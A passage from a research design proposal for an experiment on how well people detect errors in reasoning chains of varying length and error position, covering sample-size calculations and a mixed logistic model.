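Each person would read six flawed chains and six sound ones, all from different problems, with two of each kind at every length. The flawed chains would cover six of the nine versions, with each error position appearing twice. Readers would know that some chains were sound and would get no feedback until the end. For each chain, they would report no error, identify the step with the error, or say that there was an error they could not locate. The 224 steps would take about 45 minutes at about 12 seconds per step, roughly the pace of the students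 who read plain text in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The order of the chains should be random because people may tire.

A display that reveals one step at a time and lets readers go back would record how long they spend on each step. All readers should use the same display, since the format may affect whether they find the error.

The design has limitations. A shopping order is simpler than most reasoning that people need to check, and its independent pairs leave out the long chains of inherited errors that often follow an early mistake. A second experiment could vary the number of dependent steps. The $20 is also a smaller share of the total in a longer order, so readers are less likely to notice the error by estimating the answer. Hiding the total from some of them would show whether this matters.

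### How many readers it needs

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a detection rate of 70% in one version from 55% in another. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of independent judgments needed for each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160.

Six judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's judgments are. If it is 0.1, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, to 240 per version. Nine versions then need 2,160 judgments of flawed chains, or 360 participants. If the correlation is 0.2, the experiment needs 480 participants.

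This adjustment is cautious because the same people read several versions, which removes some of the differences in skill from the comparisons. But it does not account for differences between problems. If position matters much more in some problems than in others, adding readers will not make up for having too few problems. With 24 problems, each flawed chain would have ten readers.

With 360 participants, the experiment could detect a difference of about 9 points between the shortest and longest chains, averaged over the three positions. It would be less able to show that position matters more in long chains than in short ones. Testing this interaction means comparing two differences, so the result includes random variation from four versions instead of two. Detecting a 15-point interaction therefore takes about twice as many judgments per version as detecting a 15-point difference between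 two versions, so it would need 720 participants. An interaction half as large would need four times that number.

These figures are only a starting point, because nobody has measured the intraclass correlation for this task. Dewis and colleagues chose their sample size using simulations based on data from a smaller first experiment, and researchers could do the same here.

Making errors rare would take more people. If each person read ten chains and only one was flawed, the analysis would not need to correct for the same person judging several flawed chains. But nine versions with 160 judgments each would require 1,440 people.

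### The statistical model

A mixed logistic model can analyse all of the judgments together. It is called "mixed" because it estimates overall effects while allowing for differences between readers and between problems:

log-odds(reader *i* reports an error) = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*p*</sub> + *f* · *L* + *F* · (*s* + *c* · *L* + *d* · *R* + *e* · *L* · *R*)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is reader *i*'s general tendency to report errors, and *b*<sub>*p*</sub> is the tendency of problem *p* to attract such reports. *F* is 1 for a flawed chain and 0 for a sound one. *L* is −1, 0 or 1 for chains of 8, 16 or 32 steps, and *R* is −1, 0 or 1 for errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

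| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| *s* | Do readers report errors more often in flawed chains than in sound ones? |
| *f* | Do false alarms become more common when the length doubles? |
| *c* | Does doubling the length change how well readers tell flawed chains from sound ones? |
| *d* | Are later errors easier or harder to detect? |
| *e* | Does the effect of position depend on length? |

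A negative *c* would mean that readers become worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones as length increases. Raw detection rates could hide this decline. For example, if *f* is 0.5, *c* is −0.5 and the error is halfway through, readers report errors in flawed chains equally often at every length, but only because their growing suspicion offsets their declining ability. The experiment therefore needs as many sound chains as flawed ones.

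The model assumes that each doubling of length has the same effect, so it could miss the "sweet spot" at medium length that Friedman and colleagues proposed. Adding a term for *L*² would test for one. To study localization, researchers could fit the length and position terms to flawed chains alone, using whether a person names the right step as the outcome.

The coefficient *c* measures the effect of length at a fixed relative position. The comparisons at steps 4 and 8 would show whether the result changes when the absolute position is fixed instead.

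The main model should leave out reading time. If people miss more errors in long chains because they spend less time on each step, adjusting for time would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. A second model could include the time spent on the flawed step. If *c* then moved towards zero, shorter reading might explain some of the misses. But readers may also spend longer on a step because they have already noticed the error, so a firmer answer would require randomly assigning people different amounts of time per step.
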